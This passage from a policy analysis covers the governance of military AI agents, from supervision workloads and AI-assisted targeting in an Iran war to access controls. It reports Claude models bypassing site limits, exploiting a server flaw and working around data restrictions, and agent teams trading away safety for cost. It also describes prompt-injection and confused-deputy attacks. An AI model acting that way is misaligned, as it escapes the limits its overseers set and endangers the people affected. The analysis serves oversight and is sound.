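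The design also has limits. In the first sprint, crews ran a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes both baseline runs and runs with companies' tools in the most recent sprint, but gives no error rates. When the baseline comes first, practice may explain some of the improvement, though it can't explain a plan that appears in under a minute. The developers also sat beside the operators and adjusted their software to the exercise, so it might do worse in a war that looked different. In DASH 3, organisers had to add bad weather by hand.

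The published error rates compare options made by software with options made by people. They don't measure how often a crew using the software picks a bad option, which is the figure that matters when a commander approves a target.

### How many agents one person can supervise

As an illustration, suppose each agent produces 12 outputs a day, such as draft orders or proposed changes to a network, and a supervisor needs five minutes to check each one. Checking one agent's work then takes an hour a day, and checking eight agents' work fills an eight-hour day, leaving no time for breaks or other duties. Twenty agents would produce 240 outputs, leaving the supervisor two minutes for each. The records would look the same as with eight agents, because someone would still have approved every output.

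CNAS expects that people will be unable to supervise everything AI does and will have to trust it. That is probably right if commands keep adding agents without changing how they check them, but commands have several other options.

A supervisor could still spend five minutes on each check but review only a random sample of 96 of the 240 outputs. If 12 of the 240 contained a serious mistake, the sample would catch at most about five, and about seven would go through unchecked. Sampling is a good way to learn how often agents make mistakes. It suits situation reports, which someone can correct later, but not actions that take effect immediately.

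Checking outputs according to risk makes better use of the same day. If 24 of the outputs would change a network or issue an order, the supervisor could spend 15 minutes on each and use the remaining two hours to check a sample of 24 from the other 216. This depends on sorting the outputs correctly. An agent that labels its own work "low risk" also determines which of its mistakes a person will see, so a fixed list of risky actions is safer.

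A second agent could read all 240 and pass the 24 most doubtful to the supervisor, who would have 20 minutes for each. The supervisor would never see the mistakes that both agents missed, and two agents built on the same model may well miss the same ones.

The last choice is to add people. Giving all 240 outputs five minutes each takes 20 hours, or two and a half reviewers. That could still save labor, because if each output would take a person an hour to produce, the same work would need 30 people. A command that can't find the reviewers could limit each supervisor to eight agents. At that limit, the ten people in one of Nichols's units could check only 80 agents, even if they all did nothing but review.

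The five-minute figure is the least certain number here, because checking a proposed firewall change properly may mean finding out who uses the connection, which could take an hour. Commands should time people doing real checks, with some planted errors, before deciding how many agents one person can supervise.

### When no agent takes responsibility

Having agents check one another is the cheapest of these choices, but there is now good evidence that it often works less well than hoped. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. In one experiment, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No software could do both,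 so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Each team had eight coders and a project manager that split up the job. The researchers tried five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically with about 30 runs for each arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing one agent therefore reveals little about how a team will perform, and a team that does well on one task may do badly on another.

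Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else, explained most of the gap on the sepsis task. The coders kept to their own parts of the program. Teams ran the finished software on real data less often, so they found fewer of the harmful results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task, the link was much weaker and was consistent for only one model.

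Neither group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This combination brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a lone agent. Teams on the news task also came close to that level, except with one model, whose team remained eight points behind.

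A cyber protection team made of agents could easily have the same problem. If one agent patches computers, another changes the firewall and a third isolates suspicious machines, each may do its job correctly while together they cut off a headquarters. Canter's proposal to run requirement, analysis and routing agents in parallel has a similar weakness, since none of them is responsible for checking whether the project is worth doing.

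Rules for such teams should require a written statement of what must keep working, and should assign one agent to check the combined result. That agent will need wider access than the others, which conflicts with the usual advice to limit what each agent can reach. It can't take over the commander's responsibility, so a person has to answer for the whole team.

The remedy needs testing on the Army's own systems. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, whereas Eubank said his command had deliberately avoided commercial frontier models. They also used a lone agent as the benchmark for success, and that agent may itself sacrifice safety too readily to cut costs.

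### Which tasks have moved, and whether posts have followed

Agents already search Army networks for threats, attack those networks in exercises and help write situation reports. They can generate options for battle managers in simulations, but the published results do not show crews relying on those options in combat. Automatic network defence is at the pilot stage, and offensive agents are still planned. In staff work, drafting is the most advanced use, as the after-action reports on GenAI.mil show. Sending each task to the right office, which Canter considers the best candidate, is still mostly a proposal.

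There is no good public evidence that operators or staff officers have lost their posts to agents. Army Cyber Command tells its workforce that agents will not replace people, AFCEA reports, and Eubank said in August that he was creating agents to "augment" the workforce. *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (Axios, 2026) reports that he had said in April that it was "not just about augmenting the human", and that officials were discussing which processes they could eventually automate in full. In November the Pentagon was making AI a "fundamental requirement" of training for its cybersecurity staff, and the official who described the plans also discussed recruitment (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). So far, then, the skills required are changing faster than the number of jobs.

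That could change quickly in cyber defence, because the Army is building its agents role by role. A budget official can compare an agent network analyst with a human one far more easily than they can compare a general-purpose assistant with half of a staff officer's work. Cost and limited computing power may slow this down. Eubank said that token prices, the fees for each piece of text a model processes, were one reason to avoid the commercial models, and that the command would never have enough computing power. The first sign of replacement would probably be a cyber protection team with fewer authorised posts, or vacancies that the command stops trying to fill.

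## Setting the human role in targeting and battle management

In the Air Force's experiments, battle managers could accept a bad recommendation from their software without anyone getting hurt. In 2026 American forces used AI to help pick and plan targets in a war with Iran, and the Pentagon began building agents to do more of that work. Officials say people still approve every strike. Rules for this work therefore need to specify what the person approving a strike must know about the target, and what they must have the time and authority to do.

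### What Agent Network is supposed to do

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to have agents offer commanders targeting options within seconds. The CDAO leads the project with the military commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Agent Network builds on command software from Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, and on agent-coordination technology from Lumbra, a newer company.

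The Department of War promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders will stay in charge of every decision. The promise about striking is clear, but the promise about selecting depends on what "select" means. If agents read 10,000 reports and offer a commander three buildings to attack, the commander chooses among those three, but the agents have already ruled out everything else.

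### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose an enemy might be storing missiles in a warehouse near a port. The table shows how an agent could handle each step of the kill chain for that warehouse. Some steps are hypothetical, but Maven already did several others in Iran. It combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike and generated courses of action, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

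| Step | What the agent does | Kind of choice | What the commander sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Sends a drone to the warehouse instead of a nearby bridge | Filtering | Nothing |
| Combine | Decides that a truck in a photograph and a radio message belong to the same missile unit | Interpreting | One symbol on a map |
| Identify | Labels the warehouse a missile store, partly from an old database entry | Interpreting | The label, perhaps with a confidence score |
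| Prioritise | Places it fourth among 60 possible targets | Ranking | The top ten |
| Match | Compares aircraft, weapons and routes | Ranking | Three options |
| Decide | Waits | None | The chance to approve, reject or ask for more |
| Assess | Judges from new images whether the strike worked | Interpreting | "Destroyed", or a proposal to strike again |

The agent makes five choices before the commander makes any. The commander can still weigh the weapon, the timing and the danger to people nearby, but those judgments all depend on the warehouse holding missiles. If the agent found a report that a furniture company had rented the building but gave it little weight, the commander may never learn of the report.

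A rule that requires approval of the strike covers only the sixth row. To cover the third row as well, the rule could require the commander's screen to show the label's date, its source and any evidence against it.

### How fast Maven worked in Iran

Most of the public evidence on AI targeting in a large war comes from Maven's use in Iran. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol, another official, said at the same conference that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000.

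Other sources support the reported length of the campaign, which began on 28 February. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) also gives 38 days and more than 13,000 targets. President Trump declared a ceasefire on 7 April, according to Military Times (2026). The Washington Times (2026) gives 39 days, which is the total if both the first and last days are counted.

Over 38 days, American forces struck a target every 4.2 minutes on average. Many teams work at the same time, so this average does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target. If 50 teams had shared the targets evenly and worked around the clock, each would have had three and a half hours per target.

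The pace was also uneven. Forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Hundreds of the early targets were preplanned, so staff could have reviewed them before the war. About 4,000 others were "dynamic" targets that forces attacked as they appeared, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). People probably had much less time to examine those.

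Claims about the time Maven saved vary widely. In his May testimony, Stanley said that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Maven as condensing hours or days of strike planning into minutes. These could all be true of different steps, but nobody explained when the timing started and stopped. None of the figures shows how long a person spent on the evidence for a target, which matters most for oversight.

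It is also unclear how much of this work an AI agent did. Defense One (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude as one part of the larger Maven system. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets and instead helped identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The two accounts may differ mostly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target when an officer accepts it. Either way, the campaign shows people working quickly with AI recommendations, but it is weaker evidence about agents that plan their own searches.

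### Errors, and the school in Minab

There is little independent evidence of how accurate Maven is. Air Force Times cites reporting from 2024 that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has changed a good deal since then.

Civilian deaths are hard to connect to AI. ProPublica reports that in March a monitoring group had counted more than 1,200 civilians killed by American and Israeli strikes in Iran, but that count doesn't separate the strikes that AI helped plan. The same problem arose in February 2024, when the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. An American official said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets, the first time the US military had said so about particular strikes, according to Airwars. Iraq's government said the strikes had hit civilian sites.

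The best documented error is the strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the war. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the account below relies on journalists and their unnamed sources.

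The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed it that way. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, reportedly turned that data into strike coordinates without checking it against current images, according to Just Security. An American analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system with no link to the main intelligence database, so the note did not reach the people planning the strike.

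The Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, but senior officers bypassed them for "expediency", three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Egypt Independent adds that they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war.

Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike on an Iranian school. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent data. This account of Bloomberg's report comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for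 Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a summary by a partisan commentator (Erfan, 2026), but Chinese state television described the findings in much the same way. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

These accounts can largely be reconciled. People created the wrong label and bypassed the warnings, and some of them may also have checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking for them. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. If that is right, the software both failed to catch the error and passed it on.

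Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also summarises Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, but it can't correct the official databases. Staff must also do more to review and refresh planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

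### Davidovic's argument that judgment has already moved

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that with some AI agents, having a person make the final targeting decision is no longer enough. Officials point to that final decision when they defend AI targeting. Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, is writing about agents built on large language models that combine reports from many sources into one picture, a task called "data fusion". She illustrates the task with Lattice, a command system that its maker, Anduril, says can turn data from thousands of sensors into decisions faster than people could. She notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice has such an agent at its core, but she expects armed forces to use them for data fusion.

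She identifies four features that make these agents useful. *Initiative* lets an agent decide when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person. For example, it might accept a lower confidence score because it remembers that shade from trees changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle last time. *Interpretation* lets it decide what conflicting reports and its own instructions mean.

*Goal-seeking* lets an agent turn an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals and reorder them as the situation changes. Whether its actions match the commander's intent then depends on how the model interprets the order. *Memory* lets the agent use past events to judge new ones, so it may treat two cases differently that look identical to an observer. The observer can't easily tell whether the agent used additional information or made a mistake.

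Each feature moves some authority from people to the agent. Davidovic separates the authority to make morally important choices from the authority to form the beliefs behind them, and argues that agents take over part of both.

People want human judgment in the kill chain for different reasons, including safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions. Davidovic proposes a minimum standard that should satisfy all of them: human judgment must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification for what happened. The main reasons forces strike one building rather than another are usually the aims of the operation and the data about possible targets. If agents process both, the judgment of the person who approves the strike explains very little. She concludes that these agents can't meet the requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in the draft text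 of the UN weapons talks.

She answers three objections:

- People exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that people needn't make every decision, but argues that an agent which rewrites its goals and learns from experience leaves its designers too far from the result.
- People can supervise the agent while it works. She replies that it makes too many decisions too quickly, so they would need another AI system to watch it. They would then be judging whether the agents were performing well, and not whether a building was a lawful target.
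- A person still makes the final decision. Her answer is an analogy, in which a police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video showing that he was somewhere else. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. The main explanation is what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

Davidovic rejects a ban on such agents in data fusion and battle management as unrealistic, because armed forces are already adopting them. She would instead stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it can't work, and put more effort into testing, including tests of people and machines together, and into controls that don't rely on a language model to interpret them. She would also limit how far removed human judgment can be from the outcome, depending on what that judgment is meant to achieve.

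### How well the argument holds up

The prosecutor analogy fits Minab well. Whoever approved the strike was working from a file that listed the school as a military building, and that label explains the deaths better than the approval does. But people had failed to update the file. Commanders relied on other people to filter information long before there were AI agents, and hardly anyone would say those commanders exercised no judgment. An argument that such filtering makes a commander's decision meaningless would also rule out ordinary military staffs.

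Davidovic is most convincing about responsibility, which does change when an agent does the filtering. A court can question and punish the police officer in the analogy, but if an agent leaves out the crucial report, nobody chose to leave it out. A partial remedy is to make a named person answer for how the agent filters, with the power to change its settings and a duty to inspect what it discards.

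Her conclusion about control depends more on how engineers build the agent. She argues that a language model will have to interpret even explicit rules in the software about when to ask a person. Yet one of her remedies is to build parts of the system that a language model does not interpret. Ordinary code could block any proposed target building that lacks a satellite image from the past 30 days. The agent could still act on its own initiative elsewhere, but it couldn't decide that an older image was good enough.

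An event can also have more than one main explanation. If a commander examines the sources and rejects a third of the options, the commander's judgment explains a lot about what forces strike. If the commander rejects one option in a thousand, Davidovic may well be right about that headquarters. Her paper contains no measurements of how often commanders reject options.

Her argument shows that a final signature does not prove human control, but it does not show that control is impossible. Her proposal to limit the distance between judgment and outcome assumes that people can still exercise some control. The Department of War, by contrast, says that Agent Network will keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", but its announcement doesn't specify what commanders will see, how long they will have or who will check the agents' filtering.

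### What waiting can cost

The case for speed is strongest when the enemy determines how much time there is to respond, as when missiles are already in flight. The White House said American forces intercepted more than 700 ballistic missiles and more than 1,000 attack drones during the Iran campaign.

The enemy also sets the deadline for some attacks. Suppose a mobile launcher will be ready to fire at a base in eight minutes. If approving a strike takes ten, the missile will already be in the air, and people at the base may die because a headquarters was being careful. Delay can also lose a battle if the other side's AI agents find and hit targets first. The campaign against Iran doesn't show how often that would happen in a war between equals, because Iran was a much weaker opponent.

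At Minab, by contrast, the school had been in the same place for years and would still have been there the next day. The deadline came from the planned start of an American campaign. Spending another hour looking at recent images would have had little downside and might have saved more than 150 people.

Checking fixed targets would also take relatively few people. Half an hour of independent checking for each of the 13,000 targets comes to 6,500 hours, or full-time work for about 22 people on eight-hour shifts over 38 days. At four hours per target, it would take about 170 people. They would have to be skilled analysts, and they would need to check the first day's targets in advance. But Maven now has more than 100,000 users, so a shortage of staff is a poor reason for skipping the check.

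Faster software will make approval look like a bigger problem than it is. If preparing an option takes ten hours and approving it takes ten minutes, approval is less than 2% of the total time. If an agent prepares the same option in 30 seconds, approval becomes 95% of the total without taking any longer. Commanders trying to save time will then look at approval first, although it may be the only remaining step in which a person examines the target.

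### Choosing an arrangement

Five arrangements could preserve some human authority over these agents. The last row of the table adds a software check like the one Maven gained after Minab. Palantir helped build that check and sells Maven, so the check counts here as a supplier's proposal.

| Arrangement | Cost in time | How it fails | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Minutes to hours per target, with the longest queues when fighting is heaviest | The person accepts a label that nobody has checked | Reviewers approve almost everything, and hard cases take no longer than easy ones |
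| Supervision with a veto | Almost none unless someone steps in | Nobody notices in time, and silence counts as consent | Vetoes are very rare, or arrive too late |
| Limits set in advance | Hours or days of planning, and none during the mission | The situation changes, or the limits leave something out | Strikes hit the wrong thing without breaking any limit |
| Authority graded by risk | Little for routine actions and more for dangerous ones | Someone, or the agent, classes a dangerous action as routine | Serious incidents come from the "routine" group |
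| Two-person checks | Twice the staff time, but little delay if both work at once | Both people rely on the same wrong data | The two almost never disagree |
| Software re-check (supplier's proposal) | Probably seconds | It misses the same error, or people check less because it exists | Later human reviews find errors that it passed |

Requiring a person to approve each action gives people the most control in theory. It suits fixed targets, where there is usually time to examine the evidence. It works badly for incoming missiles, since a person who has four seconds to approve an interception can do little except agree.

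A veto, which lets the system act unless a supervisor stops it, is better suited to defence, where doing nothing can be more dangerous than acting. It is a poor safeguard for attacks on buildings, because the strike goes ahead if the supervisor is distracted or has lost the connection.

Setting limits in advance lets people think before they are under pressure. A commander might allow attacks only on launchers, only inside a marked area and only for the next hour. But people have to base the limits on the information they have. A list of protected sites would not have saved the school if the list had come from the same outdated database. Limits therefore need an expiry time and a rule that stops the agent when it meets something the limits don't cover.

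Setting an agent's authority by the risk of each action saves the most human attention, but, as in cyber work, the agent should not grade the risk of its own actions. At Minab, the database listed the school as part of a naval base, so a system that graded risk by type of target would probably have passed it as an ordinary military target. Grading risk by the age of the latest image or the distance to the nearest homes would be safer.

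Two-person checks help only if the two people can make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of wrongly labelled targets. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. If both read the same label on the same screen, they may miss the same 20%, in which case the second signature adds only false reassurance. The second reviewer should start from the original images and reports, without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

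The software re-check addresses a fault in the school strike, and a machine can reread every target file without getting tired. Nobody has published a test of how many bad targets the re-check catches. It could also encourage the belief that Maven would detect bad data, which contributed to the error. Commands should use the re-check to send doubtful targets to people, who should still review the other targets too.

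The best rule would combine several of these arrangements according to who sets the deadline and how bad a mistake could be:

- For a fixed target, two people should separately confirm what the building is now, and a commander should then approve the strike.
- For a mobile launcher, commanders should agree in advance on the area, the kinds of target and the acceptable risk to civilians, and a person should still approve each attack whenever there is time.
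- For incoming missiles, the system could act within strict limits while a supervisor watches and can stop it.

A fixed target should not move into a faster category because the headquarters is behind schedule. The commander should be able to shorten a check in an emergency, but the record should show who did it and why. Under such a rule, someone would have had to sign for bypassing the alerts in the Minab case.

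### When approval becomes a rubber stamp

Even a well-chosen arrangement can become less effective with use. Richard and colleagues say a supervisor needs a good idea of what the system is doing and will probably do next, knowledge of its limits, and the authority and enough time to step in. Agents weaken these conditions because their reasoning is hard to inspect and their behaviour changes as they adapt and build up memory. They also leave less time to intervene while giving each person more to watch.

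Richard and colleagues review research that finds a consistent trade-off. More automation usually improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but operators become less aware of the situation and recover less well when the automation fails. Reliable automation can make this worse, because people pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right. The time available to intervene is one of the best predictors of whether a supervisor can take over successfully, and it often matters more than experience.

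Showing people how an AI system works tends to improve their awareness, but some displays add to their workload, and explanations can make a wrong recommendation look more plausible.

Richard and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical system that keeps reassigning tasks as the condition of military units changes. The number of items each officer has to watch depends on the system's output, not the number of staff, so officers have the least time to step in when the fighting is most intense. As with reviews of drafted reports, a high approval rate may mean good output or careless checking. Once officers approve nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. Richard and colleagues propose that commands record each rejection and the reason for it.

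Automation bias takes two forms, and both matter in targeting. A person can act on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on the furniture warehouse, or fail to act because the system raised no alarm, as some staff at Central Command may have done. Logs of approvals and rejections can help reviewers find the first kind of error but are almost no help with the second, because the system made no recommendation to approve or reject.

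A command can't tell from general research on automation how its own officers will behave with a particular agent. Richard and colleagues left supervision out of their assessment of testing methods because studying it requires experiments on people, and they call it a research priority. The Air Force's battle management experiments don't settle that question either.

A command could test its own officers for this bias. It could give one group 100 simulated targets with an agent's recommendations, ten of which are wrong, and give a similar group the same targets without recommendations. If the officers working alone strike two of the ten bad targets and those with the agent strike five, the recommendations have caused three more mistakes. The command would have to weigh these against any improvement on the other 90 targets. To test for the second form of bias, it should include some files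 with old data that the software fails to flag.

The command should then repeat the exercise at a faster pace. If officers catch eight of the ten bad targets when they see six options an hour, but only four when they see 30, the command has evidence for limiting how many options an agent may send to one person. That limit should also apply in wartime, when commanders will most want to raise it.

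## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

An agent may make hundreds of searches, file copies and handovers to other agents while preparing a strike, and an officer's approval of the strike does not cover these steps. Between approvals, the agent is limited mainly by its permissions, which determine which files it can open, which systems it can change and whom it can send things to.

Those permissions are often broader than anyone intended, because an agent may run under its user's account. Suppose a sergeant can open 50,000 files on a shared drive. She opens perhaps ten a day and never looks in the folder of medical records that somebody forgot to lock. An agent running under her account can search all 50,000 in minutes and copy a line from those records into a report. The unlocked folder did little harm while only people were using the drive.

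An agent can also misuse access it is supposed to have. In August an AI assistant in Australia reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not put the other customer back. An agent that books cargo space for one army unit could similarly remove another unit from a waiting list.

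### The allied guidance

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote it with America's NSA and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cyber agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance is not binding, but the NSA (2026) encouraged defence organisations to adopt its measures. The agencies sort the risks into five groups and give an invented example of each.

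| Risk | The agencies' example | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent relies on, then changes contracts and approves payments | The agent had broad access that nobody reviewed after launch |
| Design and configuration | An attacker gets into customer accounts through a scheduling add-on, then moves on to billing | The system relied on old permission checks instead of checking each request |
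| Behaviour | Someone asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them | The agent could write almost anywhere, whoever was asking |
| Structural | Agents hand one another vague tasks until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's invented results | The agents trusted messages from other agents |
| Accountability | Several agents share a decision about a payment and get it wrong | The logs are too fragmented to show which agent caused the error |

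The purchasing example is what security specialists call a "confused deputy", in which someone without authority gets a trusted agent to use its authority for them. The attack takes longer to notice because the logs show a trusted agent apparently doing its job. In intelligence work, an enemy may be able to attack without any access to the system, through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document for an agent to read and follow. An AI agent doing intelligence work is especially exposed because its job includes reading enemy material.

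The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives first, such as dropping a repetitive task of little value.

The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, is not following that advice. In June, about two months after the guidance came out, it launched Agent Network to offer commanders targets. The agencies want organisations to prioritise containing risks and reversing mistakes over efficiency, but Hegseth wrote in January that moving too slowly was the greater danger.

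The low-risk limit would forbid most intelligence and operations work if a drafter applied it literally. But the agencies also explain how to control "high-impact" actions, which suggests they don't expect every agent to stay with trivial tasks. Their advice is more useful as a starting point. A unit would begin with a low-risk version of the task and give the agent more access as evidence accumulates, with a named person approving each further step.

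### Identity, access and logs

The agencies want every agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that it doesn't use a person's login or share one with other agents. A register should list each agent and its approved role, and systems should refuse any agent that is not on it. Official counts of the agents on GenAI.mil range from 60,000 to "hundreds of thousands", and a register would at least show how many there are.

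Under the principle of *least privilege*, an agent gets only the access its task requires. For powerful actions, the agencies recommend credentials that are issued when the agent needs them and expire when the job is done. The system should also check permission at every request, because circumstances may have changed since the agent started work. An agent should not be able to change its own permissions, and any authority it passes to another agent should expire at a set time and be recorded.

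The Pentagon's software teams have similar advice in DoW's *Play*, a guide from a working group at the Department of War (DoW). The group would manage an agent's access like that of a "service account", an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. It also sets out six levels of autonomy, which a team chooses separately for each task:

- Level 0: the agent only gives advice.
- Level 1: it drafts material that a person applies by hand.
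- Level 2: it proposes a specific change for a person to accept or reject.
- Level 3: it runs commands in a closed-off environment.
- Level 4: it submits a finished change, but a person decides whether to merge it into the software.
- Level 5: it puts changes into service by itself, which the group does not recommend for most environments.

Impact Level 2 is a rating for the least sensitive data. Teams working with anything above it should by default keep their agents at levels 0 and 1, where agents can advise and draft but not act, until the teams have tested their controls. GenAI.mil is rated Impact Level 5, so its agents would face the same limits if the same default applied there.

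Isolation limits how far damage spreads when an agent goes wrong. The agencies propose putting high-risk agents in separate parts of the network and preventing every agent from writing to the logs of its own behaviour. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentioned live monitoring, alerts and a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

The logs should cover users' requests, the tools the agent called, the information it retrieved, its use of memory and any change in its permissions. The agencies acknowledge that these logs can become huge and repetitive. If nobody reads them while the agent is working, they may help investigators later but won't stop a harmful action.

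The agencies want a person to approve actions that are damaging or hard to reverse before the agent takes them, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. DoW's working group warns that reviewers who can't keep up with an agent's output provide only "compliance theater". Tighter permissions reduce the reviewers' workload, because nobody has to review an action the agent can't take.

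One of the agencies' suggestions, letting a group of agents approve actions with moderate stakes by consensus, looks weak. In the experiments on teams of Claude agents, having agents review one another's work did not reliably make the results safer.

### When stated restrictions fail

Telling an agent not to do something does not guarantee that it won't. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state or local government in the United States. Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around limits in its own web tool.

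Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal effects and were much less serious than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved. The cases show that a leading model can bypass restrictions even when its own maker is running it, but not how often an agent on a military network would do the same, since the tasks and controls there are different.

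Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It did this instead of relying on firmer instructions.

Rules for military agents should also distinguish between telling an agent not to do something and preventing it from doing it. Whether an agent obeys an instruction not to email anyone outside the headquarters depends on how the model interprets it, but a mail server that refuses outside addresses will block the email whatever the model does. Precise instructions still help. DoW's working group criticized "try not to" and recommends "you must not", followed by the exact kind of data to withhold. It also wants automated scanning of the agent's output, because it considers no single layer sufficient.

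Technical limits can fail too, as the one in Claude's web tool did, so operators should log every request that a system refuses. An agent that tries a forbidden address five times in a morning may have a badly written task, or it may be following someone else's instructions. Either way, a person should review what the agent is doing before it tries again.

### What the Pentagon has turned into rules

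The Pentagon has made some of this binding for software. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, makes developers fully accountable for code that AI generates or changes. Staff may put non-public information only into approved AI tools on the department's own systems. Suppliers of those tools must guarantee by contract that they won't use government data to train outside models. Designated officials must be able to audit how people use the tools.

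The second measure concerns how secrets are handled. On 5 October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). He wanted a small deployment to start within six months. Seven weeks after the order, the Defense Department was rolling the system out (Federal News Network, *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling*, 2026).

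| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Accepting an AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function | A human reviewer, under a process that each service or agency sets up |
| Accepting other AI-generated code | Whoever reviews code that people write, with the same or similar checks |
| Allowing an AI tool for software development | Officials in the department's cybersecurity approval process |
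| Granting an exception to the software instruction | Not named in the instruction, which sends requests to an online portal |
| Running the classification pilot | The Air Force's top civilian official |
| Classifying a piece of information for the first time | Traditionally, specially designated officials; the pilot could change how they do it |

The software instruction leaves gaps in how agents are governed. Its AI provisions cover the code AI produces and the tools developers use, but do not mention agents. They also don't specify the reviewer's rank or require the reviewer to be someone other than the developer. The instruction exempts early research and prototypes until they enter acquisition or operational use, and it does not change the Director of National Intelligence's rules for intelligence systems.

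It is also unclear whether the instruction covers an agent that a sergeant builds on GenAI.mil by describing a task in ordinary language. One clause requires performance benchmarks and a risk assessment for "each AI-enabled capability". If every agent counts as a separate capability, units would need more than 60,000 sets of benchmarks, even by the lowest official count. But if the whole portal counts as one capability, a single set might cover everything from travel forms to staff estimates. Drafters could require benchmarks for each type of task and have units store each agent's instructions the way they store code, with a record of every change.

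The classification pilot could affect every agent, because access controls on classified networks depend on how information is labelled. If ACME labels a Secret document as unclassified, an agent that follows every rule may still pass it to the wrong person.

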